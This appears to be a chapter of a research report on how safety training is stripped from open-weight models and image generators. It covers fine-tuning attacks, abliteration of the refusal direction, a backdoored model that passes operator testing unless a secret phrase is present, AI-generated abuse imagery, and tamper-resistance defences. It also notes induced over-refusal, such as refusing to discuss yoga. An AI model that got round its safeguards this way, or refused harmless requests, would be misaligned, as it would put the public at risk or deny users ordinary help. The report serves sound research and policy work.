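Developers use thousands or millions of examples to make a model safe. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) found that ten examples could undo most of that work. They fine-tuned a small version of Llama 2, whose weights Meta had published, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose weights were private but which customers could pay OpenAI to fine-tune. In the simplest attack, each example paired a harmful request with an answer that complied. They then gave the models 330 new harmful instructions, and GPT-4 scored each response for harmfulness from 1 to 5. The table gives the share of responses that scored 5.

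| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama 2 7B, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 examples of an obedient character | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 72.1% |
| Alpaca, a public dataset | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly, a public dataset | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

The first attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo cost less than $0.20. The obedient-character examples contained nothing harmful. They taught the model to take on a new identity and carry out ordinary requests, and it went on to carry out harmful ones as well. (The third row gives the best result from several lengths of training.)

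Alpaca and Dolly are collections of everyday instructions and answers that developers use to make models more helpful, so the last two rows show how far a business might weaken refusals by accident. Qi and colleagues suggest that the model may forget part of its earlier training, or that training it to be more helpful works against training it to be harmless. Refusals weakened much less than they did under the deliberate attacks, but a business that trusted the original model's safeguards might not notice the change.

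Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, fine-tuned the largest Llama 2 model, the most capable open-weight model at its release, to remove its refusals. They needed only one graphics processor because their method trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The original model refused 744 of 783 harmful questions (95%), and the altered one refused 5 (0.6%). The altered model also answered most of a separate set of 103 questions about copyright, a subject the training examples had not covered.

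The cost soon fell further. *Badllama 3* (2024) reports that standard fine-tuning removed the refusals from a Llama 3 model of the same size in 45 minutes, for less than $2.50 of rented computing. Lermen and colleagues' $200 budget also covered creating the training examples, so the drop in price is less steep than it looks. *Badllama 3* estimates that the computing time fell from hundreds of hours in 2022 to tens of hours in 2023 and minutes in 2024. The extra weights fit in a file of under 100 megabytes that anyone can add to their own copy of the model.

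### What the operator of a fine-tuning service can do

The operator of a fine-tuning service runs the training itself, and Qi and colleagues tried out several ways for it to intervene.

An operator can screen the customer's data. OpenAI already did, but its system let through all 100 harmful examples. Better screening was possible, since GPT-4 identified every one when given the right grading instructions. But neither system flagged the obedient-character examples, and screening cannot help with a dataset like Alpaca, which contains nothing to flag.

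The operator can also mix examples of refusals into the data. Adding 100 refusals to the 100 harmful examples cut the share of responses with the worst score from 91.8% to 23.0%. Adding ten to the ten obedient-character examples cut it from 87.3% to 13.0%. Both models were still considerably less safe than before the attack.

Finally, the operator can test the finished model and withhold it if it fails. To see whether an attacker could pass such a test, the team trained a model to comply with harmful requests only when they contained a secret phrase. On the ordinary test questions, 4.2% of its responses got the worst score, compared with 63.3% when the questions included the phrase. An operator that missed such behavior in testing could still filter the model's answers while it was in use and withdraw it after noticing misuse. Someone who fine-tunes a downloaded model can skip all of these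 checks.

Qi and colleagues told OpenAI about the attacks before publication and expected it to change its defences, so the 2023 results do not describe its current service.

### One direction for refusal

Fine-tuning a model to comply usually requires examples of compliance. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that needs none. The team studied 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. As a model reads a request, it produces activations, the intermediate numbers that Anthropic's probe also reads. These numbers can be treated as coordinates in a space with thousands of dimensions. In each model, harmful and harmless requests led to different average positions, and the team found a single direction between them that largely controlled refusal.

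When the researchers suppressed activity in that direction, the models answered most of 100 harmful instructions they had previously refused. Adding activity in the same direction was enough to make the models refuse harmless requests. One model declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga might be dangerous.

The team could make the change permanent by editing the weights so that the model no longer produced activity in that direction. This is the idea behind abliteration. Editing a model with 70 billion weights this way cost less than $5 in computing.

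An edit can suppress the activity that leads to a refusal and leave the activity that represents chemistry or French grammar almost unchanged, provided that this second activity lies in other directions, just as a walker who can't go north can still go east. The model learned its chemistry from a vast amount of text before anyone trained it to refuse. Qi and colleagues likewise inferred that safety training makes fairly superficial changes, because they needed so few examples.

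The model may still recognise that a request is harmful. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in several languages, describes 2025 research that found separate directions for recognising harm and for refusing. A jailbreak could suppress the refusal while the model's activity still marked the request as harmful.

Later work has shown that describing refusal as "a single direction" is too simple. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 sets of refusals, including refusals of requests that were unsafe, unclear or beyond the model's abilities. Each set had its own direction, though adding activity along any of them had a similar effect. Parts of the refusal behaviour survived when the researchers removed a direction, so a simple edit may leave some refusals in place. Arditi and colleagues had described their own work as proof that such a direction exists, but they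 did not know exactly what it represented, which could be an idea such as "danger", or whether larger models would have one.

The instructions supplied with a model could also affect the results. In another test, the edited 70-billion-weight Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 4.4% of requests with Meta's standard safety instructions and 62.9% without them. For Alibaba's largest Qwen model, the figure was between 78% and 80% either way. The higher Llama figure is the better guide to the risk, because anyone who runs a private copy can delete the instructions.

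### What an edited model loses

Arditi and colleagues also compared the models' abilities before and after the edit. For the largest model in each of the five families, the biggest drop on a broad test of knowledge was 1.4 percentage points, and most scores hardly moved. Scores on school mathematics changed by between −0.7 and +1.5 points. All five models scored 1.0 to 3.5 points lower on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular falsehoods. Refusal training may affect a model's answers on this test because the questions cover subjects such as conspiracy theories and stereotypes. Fine-tuning by Lermen and colleagues did no more damage, and their altered model gained a point on each of two general tests.

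These tests consist mostly of short questions, so they could miss damage to a model's performance on long tasks. There is also little reason to expect an edit to add knowledge. In the DecompBench experiments, the small Llama model without refusals could not complete any of the whole tasks.

*A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, offers a way to measure the gap between what a model will do with its safeguards and what it can do without them. In tests on Llama 3 models with their safeguards removed, larger models had greater dangerous abilities. The same cheap edit therefore becomes more dangerous as developers release more capable models.

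How often a model complies depends much less on its size. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) tested a selection of models on requests for help with election disinformation, crime and evading regulations. Unmodified models complied with 18.8% of the requests and modified ones with an average of 74.1%. Some modified models with 14 billion weights complied as often as ones with 70 billion. Compliance rates don't measure the quality of the answers, so the smaller models were not necessarily as useful to a criminal.

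### Ten minutes with a free tool

In May 2026 the Financial Times and Alice, an AI security company, tested models without their safeguards. According to the FT's story, reprinted in The Irish Times as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, the FT used a free tool to remove the refusals from Meta's Llama 3.3 without specialist hardware. The altered model answered a question about the lethal dose of a poison. A modified version of Google's Gemma 3 answered a question about a gas attack, wrote code for stealing credit card details and produced stories describing child sexual abuse.

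The test is good evidence that removing refusals no longer takes much skill. It is weaker evidence of how much the models would help an attacker, because the FT described only a few answers and gave no success rates. Reference books also already list the lethal doses of many poisons. Google replied that abliteration was a known problem for all open models. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote the tool, told the FT that he had removed the safeguards from Google's newer Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release.

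In July 2026, the counter-terrorism organisation Tech Against Terrorism published the pilot of its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark, which covered nearly 2,500 graded answers from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. Each model was given each request once, with no jailbreak or follow-up questions. The models fully refused 57% of the time. In another 15% of cases, they began with a refusal or warning but then gave the content. Compliance rose from 17% to 42% when the testers changed only the stated purpose, from causing harm to doing research.

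Two of the 27 models were downloadable versions with their refusals removed, and they complied with 89% and 100% of requests. Two models are too few for a reliable average, but the results fit Sokhansanj's. Among the unmodified models, those with open weights did not have weaker refusals than closed ones. The two safest were Claude, a closed model, and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, though Falcon3's result applies only to unmodified copies.

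The testers judged that about a third of all answers gave real help beyond what an ordinary web search would return. This is a more useful measure than compliance, though it depends on how thorough the comparison search was.

### Who counted what

Most modified models are on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. The American broadcaster NPR reported in *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (WXXI News) that the site listed more than 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024. Weidmann gave the FT a count of models made with his own tool. Two studies searched Hugging Face more broadly: *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), on how criminals use such models, and *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), on how the models spread.

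| Source of the count | Published | What it covers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Consiglieres in the Shadow* | August 2025 | "Uncensored" models, broadly defined | 11,598 |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | Repositories found with words such as "uncensored", "unlock" and "roleplay" | 8,608 |
| NPR, in WXXI News | May 2026 | Models listed as abliterated | Over 6,000 |
| Weidmann, in The Irish Times | May 2026 | Models made with his tool | Over 3,500 |
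| *Uncensored Open-weight Models* | September 2026 | Repositories linked to removing safeguards | 12,360 |

A repository is a page that usually holds one version of a model. Of the 12,360 in the most recent study, only 3,471 held original modified models. Another 8,164 held compressed copies, which need less memory to run, and the rest held merged models or training datasets. GPT-5 sorted the repositories, so some are probably in the wrong category. Weidmann's total from May is higher than the September count of originals made by all methods, so his figure must include copies, models shared elsewhere or models that the study missed.

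The number of modified models may have grown more in a year than the first and last rows suggest, because the 2025 study included Mistral-7B-v0.1, which its developer had never trained to refuse. NPR's comparison with 2024 is better evidence of growth because it covers only abliteration. But that method was new in 2024, so some of the increase may come from people who would otherwise have used fine-tuning. NCITE, a counter-terrorism research centre that receives US government support, found that abliterated models now outnumber those altered by other methods.

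Modified models are a small share of the models people publish. *Learning From the Best* (2026) counted 2,669,509 public model repositories on Hugging Face in February 2026, and the September total would be about 0.5% of that.

The download figures are harder to interpret. Weidmann told the FT that people had downloaded models made with his tool 13 million times. *The ATOM Report* (2026) tracked about 1,500 open models with a combined total of more than 3 billion downloads between November 2023 and March 2026. Mistral-7B-v0.1 had 20 million in the 2025 study, so including or leaving out one popular model can change a total considerably.

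The number of downloads also differs from the number of users. Sokhansanj notes that someone who runs a model on a new computer or rented server may download it again each time. A company may also download a model once and serve it to many customers, who are not counted. Other people use modified models through applications. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* found 1,643 projects on GitHub, a site for sharing software, that built in a modified model, recommended one or used one by default.

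### Who wants a model that does not refuse

Nobody has good data on how people use these models, because the models run on private computers. NPR collected some examples. Several people on X described making pornography with them. In a chat room for supporters of Islamic State, someone claimed to have used an "uncensored" model to research explosives for an attack. On a cybercrime forum, someone recommended Weidmann's tool to a user who wanted help with scam calls. These examples show that some people with harmful aims know about modified models, but not how many use them or whether the models made any crime easier. Samuel Hunter of NCITE was more worried that a model might cheerfully encourage an isolated person who was planning violence.

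Security testers have a legitimate use for such models because they need to reproduce attacks to defend against them, and ordinary models often refuse to help. Hunter thought police could use them to simulate terrorist plots. Researchers also need them to find out what a model could do without its safeguards, as FAR.AI did. Weidmann objects more broadly to a few companies deciding what is acceptable, and argues that power will become entrenched if only the powerful have unrestricted models. His argument is strongest for lawful subjects that models refuse to discuss, and doesn't show that everyone should have unrestricted help with weapons.

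The models are also easy to find on Hugging Face and GitHub. After a demonstration for members of Congress in April 2026, Representative Andy Ogles said such software was available on "kind of the black market", but WYSU (2026), in another version of NPR's story, pointed out that these sites are not black markets.

In September 2026 a company called Abliteration offered paid access to a modified version of Z.AI's GLM-5.3. Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* describes the company as a Californian start-up founded in 2025. Abliteration claims that the edit left the model's reasoning and coding abilities unchanged. The model still refuses to write about self-harm or to describe child sexual abuse.

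SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*, which summarises a TechCrunch report, describes the service as intended for security testing. One of the founders said that defenders had to model attackers' behaviour and move as fast as possible. Some security firms found uncensored models valuable for advanced tests, while others preferred to fine-tune existing models. Customers could add their own filters, but the company did not yet have robust identity checks, so it could not reliably distinguish security testers from criminals.

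Customers of the service need only a web browser, not the hardware that Tse and colleagues saw as a limit on using the largest open-weight models. But they give up the privacy of a downloaded copy, and the company could monitor or ban them, as any other host can.

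## Open image generators and sexual abuse imagery

The use of open image generators is better documented than the use of modified language models, because many people who use image generators share their pictures and altered models online. Some users have made sexual images of real people without their consent, and some have made images of child sexual abuse.

### The filter supplied with Stable Diffusion

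In August 2022 the London company Stability AI and its partners released Stable Diffusion, a model that turns written descriptions into pictures, and let anyone download its weights. The accompanying software included a safety filter, a separate program that checked each finished picture and replaced it with a black one if it looked sexual. An online service could keep the filter on for all its customers, but anyone who ran the model privately could leave it out.

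The filter was separate from the model's weights, unlike a language model's refusals, so the model could produce the same pictures without it. Running the model soon required little skill. Gupta (2024) wrote in Tech Policy Press that one-click toolkits let anyone with a laptop download, use and fine-tune such models.

Before training version 2.0, released in November 2022, the developers used a classifier to remove sexual pictures from the data, an approach others have since tried with language models. The new model learned from far fewer such pictures, so users who wanted it to generate them had to train it further. But the classifier had also removed many harmless pictures of people, and Stability AI loosened the filter for version 2.1 a few weeks later.

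None of this affected copies of the earlier versions. Many people had harmless reasons to keep them, because they had built tools and variants that did not work with version 2.0, or preferred the pictures the earlier versions made. People who wanted sexual images also had an obvious reason to keep them. Runway, the company that had published version 1.5, deleted its download page on Hugging Face in August 2024, but other users still had the weights and put them back on the site.

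### Abuse images in the training data

The early versions were trained on parts of LAION-5B, a public dataset of more than five billion links to images on the web, each with a caption. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023), a Stanford Internet Observatory study, searched the dataset for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). It did so mainly by comparing hashes, short codes computed from image files, with the hashes of abuse images already known to the authorities. This method finds a known image without anyone viewing it.

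Thiel found more than 3,000 suspected abuse images, and checks confirmed about a third of them, according to 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’* (2024). The true number is probably higher because hash matching misses images that nobody has catalogued and, according to SiliconANGLE's *Researchers find child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B AI training dataset* (2023), the study covered only part of the dataset.

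The Stanford Internet Observatory concluded in its summary, *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, that developers had trained popular generators directly on such material. The study did not measure how much this contributed to what the models could produce. The suspected images made up less than one in a million of the dataset's entries, and a generator can combine things it has learned from different pictures. A model might therefore still produce new illegal images even if every existing one were removed from its training data. Removing them would still be worthwhile because they show real children.

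LAION, the non-profit that published the dataset, took it offline after the study and later released a version with thousands of links removed. Fortune (2023) reported that the Stanford researchers also wanted anyone who had built a training set from LAION-5B to delete it or have it cleaned. These steps help only with future models.

Google had avoided this problem with Imagen, an image generator also built on a LAION dataset. After an audit found pornography and racist slurs in the data, the company decided in 2022 not to make the model public.

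### Variants that depict particular people

Users often adapt an image generator by training a small set of extra weights, much as Lermen and colleagues did with Llama, and share those weights as a separate file. Most of these variants add something harmless, such as a style of painting, but others reproduce the appearance of a real person.

For *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell of the University of Oxford searched public sites for variants of this second kind. They found almost 35,000, mostly on the site Civitai. These variants had been downloaded just under 15 million times since November 2022. Of the more than 2,000 they examined in detail, 96% depicted women. The people depicted ranged from celebrities to Instagram users with few followers. Many variants had descriptions or labels indicating that their makers intended them for sexual images.

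The study is good evidence of supply and demand, but it did not count the images people made. Variants averaged about 430 downloads each, and someone who downloads a file may never use it or may make thousands of pictures with it. Some variants may not have been for sexual images. However, the researchers expected their results to be a fraction of the total, since people can also share variants privately.

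### What the Internet Watch Foundation has found

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British charity that finds child sexual abuse images online and works to remove them. It reported in *IWF urges EU action as more AI child sexual abuse images found* (2026) that it found more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. The Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026) gives the totals, which cover only still images that met the legal definition of abuse material. The table shows them alongside the IWF's earlier figures for realistic AI material.

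| What the IWF counted | 2024 | 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still images | About 7,000 | Just over 4,500 | 6,310 |
| Videos | 13 | 3,443 | No figure |
| Reports containing AI imagery | 193 | 491 | No figure |

The number of still images for 2024 is an estimate. The IWF counted 8,029 images and videos in 2025, 14% more than in 2024 (*‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high*, 2026), so the 2024 total was a little over 7,000, almost all of them still images. Still images therefore fell by about a third in 2025, and the overall increase came entirely from videos. The 2025 video total is from YJLC's *AI Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2026). If the second half of 2026 matches the first, the year's total for still images will be about 12,600, well above the totals for 2024 and 2025.

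These figures cover only what the IWF's analysts found and assessed, so they depend partly on where the analysts looked and what the public reported. One report can contain many images. The report counts in the table come from *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). The IWF confirmed 312,030 reports of all kinds in 2025, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026), so those with AI imagery made up about 0.16%.

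Some AI images may be missing from the count because they look like photographs. The Internet Watch Foundation (2026) reported that analysts sometimes recognise an image as synthetic only because they know the victim and know the scene never happened. A low share of AI images therefore doesn't mean that the harm is imaginary or that no real child is involved.

Children have also reported more faked images of themselves. Report Remove, a British service that helps children take sexual images of themselves off the internet, received 420 reports involving suspected fakes in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025. The CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026) cautions that some of these images may have been made with ordinary editing software.

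### How much of this is due to open models

The IWF's totals don't show which generator produced each image, so they can't establish what share came from open models. There is other evidence that open models contributed. *Generative ML and CSAM*, an earlier study by the Stanford Internet Observatory and the child safety organisation Thorn, found that people had already used open-source generators to make abuse material. The variants in the Oxford study also depend on public weights, because users of a hosted generator can add new weights only if the operator allows it.

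Hosted generators have also produced sexual images of real people. Grok, a chatbot on the social network X, briefly let users create sexualised images of people, including Sweden's deputy prime minister, without their consent, according to UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, citing Politico. A host can withdraw such a feature, but only once it notices the problem and chooses to act.

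Nudify apps, which turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nudes, are harder to classify because customers use a hosted service that may be running an open model. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that YouTube and X sent more than 5.7 million users to such apps between December 2025 and March 2026, according to the OECD's *YouTube and X Drive Millions to AI Nudify Apps, Enabling Deepfake Abuse* (2026). The figure shows how easily people can find the apps, but not how many images they made or which models the apps used.

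Hugging Face also lets people publish Spaces, which are web pages where visitors can use a model without downloading it. In June 2026 the European non-profit AI Forensics tested popular image-editing Spaces by asking each to undress a person in an artificial picture. Seven of the top nine complied, whereas Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse such requests (Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*).

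AI Forensics also monitored the requests that Spaces received. In *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), it classified 73% as sexual. Of these sexual requests, 83% were to undress or otherwise sexualise a person (about 61% of all requests monitored), and 6.7% involved a minor. Only 3% of the Spaces audited showed any sign of checking the finished images.

Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) note that a language model did some of the classification, that they left out private and restricted Spaces, and that Hugging Face's moderation may have changed since. The figures cover one kind of tool on one site, so they don't show how people use open image models in general.

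The models in this case ran on an online service, so either Hugging Face or the person who published a Space could have filtered the requests and the pictures. Public weights made the Spaces easier to build, but the lack of moderation was a separate decision or oversight.

### Removal from hosting sites

Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, under pressure from its payment processors. The ban made these models harder to find there, though copies could reappear elsewhere, as Runway's model had. Hugging Face prohibits sexual content made without consent, yet Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found dozens of models on the site for making pornographic images of female celebrities. Many had explicit file names, so a simple search could have found them.

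In response to the findings on Spaces, a US senator asked Hugging Face what review it had carried out before image-editing tools became public, in a letter of 30 July 2026 from the Joint Economic Committee (2026) of the US Congress. Removing a Space ends access to the tool on that page, while removing downloadable weights mostly slows the spread of new copies. Slowing the spread can still prevent some abuse, because many people will not keep searching for a tool they cannot easily find.

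### British and European law

AI-generated child sexual abuse material is illegal in Britain. The Free Press Journal reported that the government had also made it illegal to adapt a model to create such material or to distribute such a model, with up to five years in prison for developing one. A government spokesperson said "We are going further by banning" these models, so parts of the ban may not yet have been in force. The IWF also wants binding rules requiring companies to develop safer models. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, has not ruled out further regulation.

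A law against adapted models lets the police act against someone who makes or shares one, even if they cannot prove who used it to make a particular image. The law works best against people who publish models openly. If someone adapts a model in private and shares nothing, the police first have to find that person's computer.

EU Regulation 1744/2026 amended the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The regulation has applied since 27 July 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026). It bans anyone from selling, putting into service or using an AI system in the EU that generates child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. These bans did not apply until 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. The maximum fine is €35 million or, for a company, 7% of its worldwide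 annual turnover if that is more.

The bans allow a provider to offer a system that could produce such material if the system has adequate technical safeguards, as the European Parliament's *AI Act* page explains. The law firm Paul, Weiss advises that the bans also apply to general-purpose generators without reasonable safeguards, even if their makers never intended them for sexual images. An open-weight developer's legal position depends largely on whether a filter that users can remove counts as adequate. The Commission has published only draft guidelines on the bans and is accepting comments on them until 8 January 2027.

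Enforcement started slowly. On the first day, nine of the ten most popular nudify websites in the EU were still accessible, according to research by the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation, cited by UA.News. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not appointed the regulators that the AI Act requires, and eleven other countries had made only temporary appointments. The Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep such apps off their services. Keeping them off may reduce the number of customers.

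The AI Act regulates AI systems and the people who supply or use them, but it doesn't replace criminal law on the images. EU lawmakers were still negotiating that law in March 2026, when the IWF called on them to criminalise AI-generated abuse material in every form (*Charity urges for ‘zero tolerance’ of ‘dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse* (2026)).

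## Attempts to build safeguards that survive modification

Enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard in a model's weights, so Casper and colleagues conclude that the practical aim is to make harmful fine-tuning as laborious as possible. A safeguard's tamper resistance is how well it survives deliberate changes to the weights. Researchers have tried to increase it either by making a model that already has dangerous knowledge hard to retrain, or by keeping dangerous texts out of the training data so that the model never learns their contents.

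### Training against simulated attacks

Ordinary refusal training does not account for what users might later do to the weights. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) introduced TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), a method that includes simulated attacks in the training. TAR starts with a model that has a simple safeguard. In each training cycle, it fine-tunes a copy of the model as an attacker would, measures how much dangerous knowledge the copy has regained, and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would regain less. The main experiments used 750 cycles, with simulated attacks of 64 steps each. A step is one adjustment of the weights after the model has processed a small batch of examples.

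In symbols, TAR looks for the weights θ that minimise

a · E[D(attack(θ))] + b · G(θ)

where D measures how dangerous the model is after an attack, E averages over the simulated attacks, and G measures how much general ability the model has lost. The constants a and b set the balance, and in these experiments a was three or four times as large as b.

The definition of D mattered a great deal. When the team defined it to make the attacked copy as bad as possible at predicting dangerous text, the simulated attacker did very badly for the first few steps and then quickly recovered. They got better results by making the attacked copy as uncertain as possible, so that it spread its probability over many next words. With enough training, this held throughout the simulated attack.

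The team tested TAR on a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights, using the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP). Its multiple-choice questions cover expert knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons without asking for anything directly dangerous. The original model answered 70.5% of the biology questions correctly, while random guessing would score 25%. An earlier method of suppressing knowledge reduced this to 31.2%, but fine-tuning brought it back to an average of 64.9%. With TAR, the score was 28.1% before fine-tuning and averaged 35.2% after 26 kinds of fine-tuning attack, most of which ran for 500 steps.

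Adding this resistance lowered the model's score on general knowledge from 67.3% to 54.7%. TAR was also less reliable against attacks that train only a small set of extra weights, the cheap method that Lermen and colleagues used on Llama 2. TAR did less to protect refusals. After fine-tuning, jailbreak prompts succeeded 63.9% of the time on the TAR model, compared with 72.5% on the ordinary one.

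### Different results from the same attacks

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) re-examined TAR, which Tamirisa and colleagues had by then claimed could resist up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. It also re-examined RepNoise, a similar defence that pushes a model's activations on harmful requests towards random noise. Qi had previously led the 2023 study in which ten examples undid most of a model's safety training.

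The team used the published models and the original code. For RepNoise, they changed only the order of the attacker's training examples, shuffling them differently in each of five runs. The published result was within the range of these runs. But at two of the learning rates they tested (the learning rate sets the size of each adjustment), the most successful attack made the model almost as harmful as one with no defence. Repeating the attacks with different random orders could also defeat TAR.

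An attacker can repeat a run and keep the best result, so a defence that usually works may still offer little protection. If one run in five succeeds, five independent runs give a 67% chance of at least one success. The results also changed with different training software, slightly different settings or a new format for the test prompts. Methods intended to erase information often left it in a form that was easy to recover.

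Qi and colleagues accepted that such defences might still make attacks harder. They wanted developers to state exactly which attacks a defence withstands, as makers of safes do. A safe rated TL-15 can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes, but the rating doesn't cover longer attempts or better tools. The current version of the TAR paper claims resistance to hundreds of steps of fine-tuning.

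### One test for many defences

Part of the difficulty was that each team tested its own defence differently. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) built a common test and applied it to 21 open-weight models, including five versions of Llama 3 that other researchers had hardened. The test covers nine kinds of tampering. Two fine-tune the model on harmless data, as a business might, and six fine-tune it on harmful data in various forms, including other languages. The last changes the model's internal activations while it runs.

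For each model and attack, the team tried 40 combinations of settings and kept the one that did the most damage. They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, depending on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing it was. They counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Without this condition, some attacks would have looked more dangerous than they were. Under the most damaging settings, one model complied with harmful requests, but its MMLU-Pro score fell from 59% to 18%, so it probably could not have helped much.

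For every model, at least one attack raised the harmfulness score above 0.74. Undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights had worst scores between 0.86 and 0.90. Among the five hardened models, the TAR version's worst score was 0.12 lower than ordinary Llama 3's, but before any attack it scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 45% for ordinary Llama 3. About 8 points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers.

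Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves to each of three models. TAR did slightly better than most, reducing the average harmfulness score after malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model but making no difference on the other two. Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD had almost no effect. CTRL and T-Vaccine damaged the models most. On the Llama models, they cut MMLU-Pro scores from around 40% to less than 10%, and malicious attacks still produced an average harmfulness score of at least 0.70.

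Some defences did better against a much weaker attack, with at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful examples. After the team tuned Booster's settings for this attack, it cut one model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. Booster may therefore be useful to a company that sells fine-tuning as a service and already screens its customers' data. But these defences failed against the full attack, which anyone who has downloaded the model can run.

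Most of the models were small. In preliminary tests on models with 32 and 70 billion weights, fine-tuning on harmful data produced scores of 0.86 and 0.93, so there is no sign that size alone protects a model.

### Attacks that need no training

TAR makes a model harder to retrain, but an attacker may not have to retrain it. Abliteration removes refusals but leaves the dangerous knowledge in place. In prefilling, the attacker supplies the start of a compliant answer and the model continues it. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tested both methods on models hardened with TAR and with a newer defence, SEAM.

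SEAM is supposed to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model. Its training includes the quantity

S = cos(g₁, g₂)

where g₁ is the direction in which the weights would have to move to make harmful answers more likely, g₂ is the corresponding direction for harmless answers, and cos is the cosine of the angle between them. S is 1 if the two directions are the same and −1 if they are opposite. SEAM's training pushes S down, so each step towards harmful answers should also make the model worse at ordinary work. Abliteration takes no training steps, so this penalty doesn't apply to it.

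The table shows how often a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion weights gave harmful answers to prompts from two standard collections, BeaverTails and AdvBench. The last column is its score on a general knowledge test before any attack.

| Safeguard | BeaverTails, before and after abliteration | AdvBench, before and after abliteration | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training only | 13% → 85% | 5% → 97% | 68.0% |
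| SEAM | 2% → 73% | 0% → 96% | 63.0% |
| TAR | 5% → 26% | 4% → 62% | 47.4% |

Prefilling alone had much less effect on models of this size, but the two methods together succeeded 80% of the time on a smaller SEAM model.

These rates favor the attacker because the researchers tried 96 edits and counted a prompt as broken if any of them worked. A single edit chosen at random broke SEAM on only 4% of BeaverTails prompts. The edit that worked best on a separate set of prompts broke it on 58%, and an attacker could easily choose an edit the same way.

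TAR held up better than SEAM, perhaps partly because the TAR model had lost so much of its general ability. TAR's exact results are also uncertain. Kuo and colleagues report a 33% success rate for abliteration on a third collection, HarmBench, in one place and 77% in another, although both figures are supposed to come from the same full search. The two AdvBench figures differ by only six points.

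Abliteration-resistant tuning (ART) applies TAR's approach to a different attack, abliteration. During training, the program abliterates the model at each layer in turn and finds the layer where this makes harmful answers most likely. It then adjusts the original weights so that the abliterated model is worse at giving such answers. On a small Gemma model, ART reduced the success rate of abliteration from 93% to 49%, but the model went from refusing no harmless requests to refusing 11% of them.

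ART alone did nothing to stop fine-tuning. On the 8-billion-weight Llama model, TAR and ART together reduced the success rate of fine-tuning from 77% to 43% and that of abliteration from 99% to 67%, but both attacks still worked often enough to be useful. Kuo and colleagues concluded that robust protection would have to remove the harmful knowledge itself.

*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, which tests a "self-destructive" safeguard similar to SEAM, also argues that resistance to fine-tuning is an incomplete test. People who run their own copy of a model can manipulate its prompts or internal activations with far fewer resources than retraining requires.

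### Leaving the knowledge out

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried the second strategy in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights and on 550 billion tokens. For some of the models, they removed texts related to biological threats from the training data.

The filter has two stages. The first checks each training document against a list of telltale terms, which a language model compiled from 24,453 documents on biology that could be misused. About 92% of the training documents contained too few of these terms to need further checking. A small classifier could then check the rest and reject those that appeared to contain the targeted knowledge. The first stage takes little computing, and the classifier used an estimated 0.83% of the computing needed to train the model.

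The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document that the word list flagged. It removed 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.4% in a shorter final phase, and many of the removed documents were harmless. A milder version used the classifier in the final phase, which reduced the share removed there to 5.0%.

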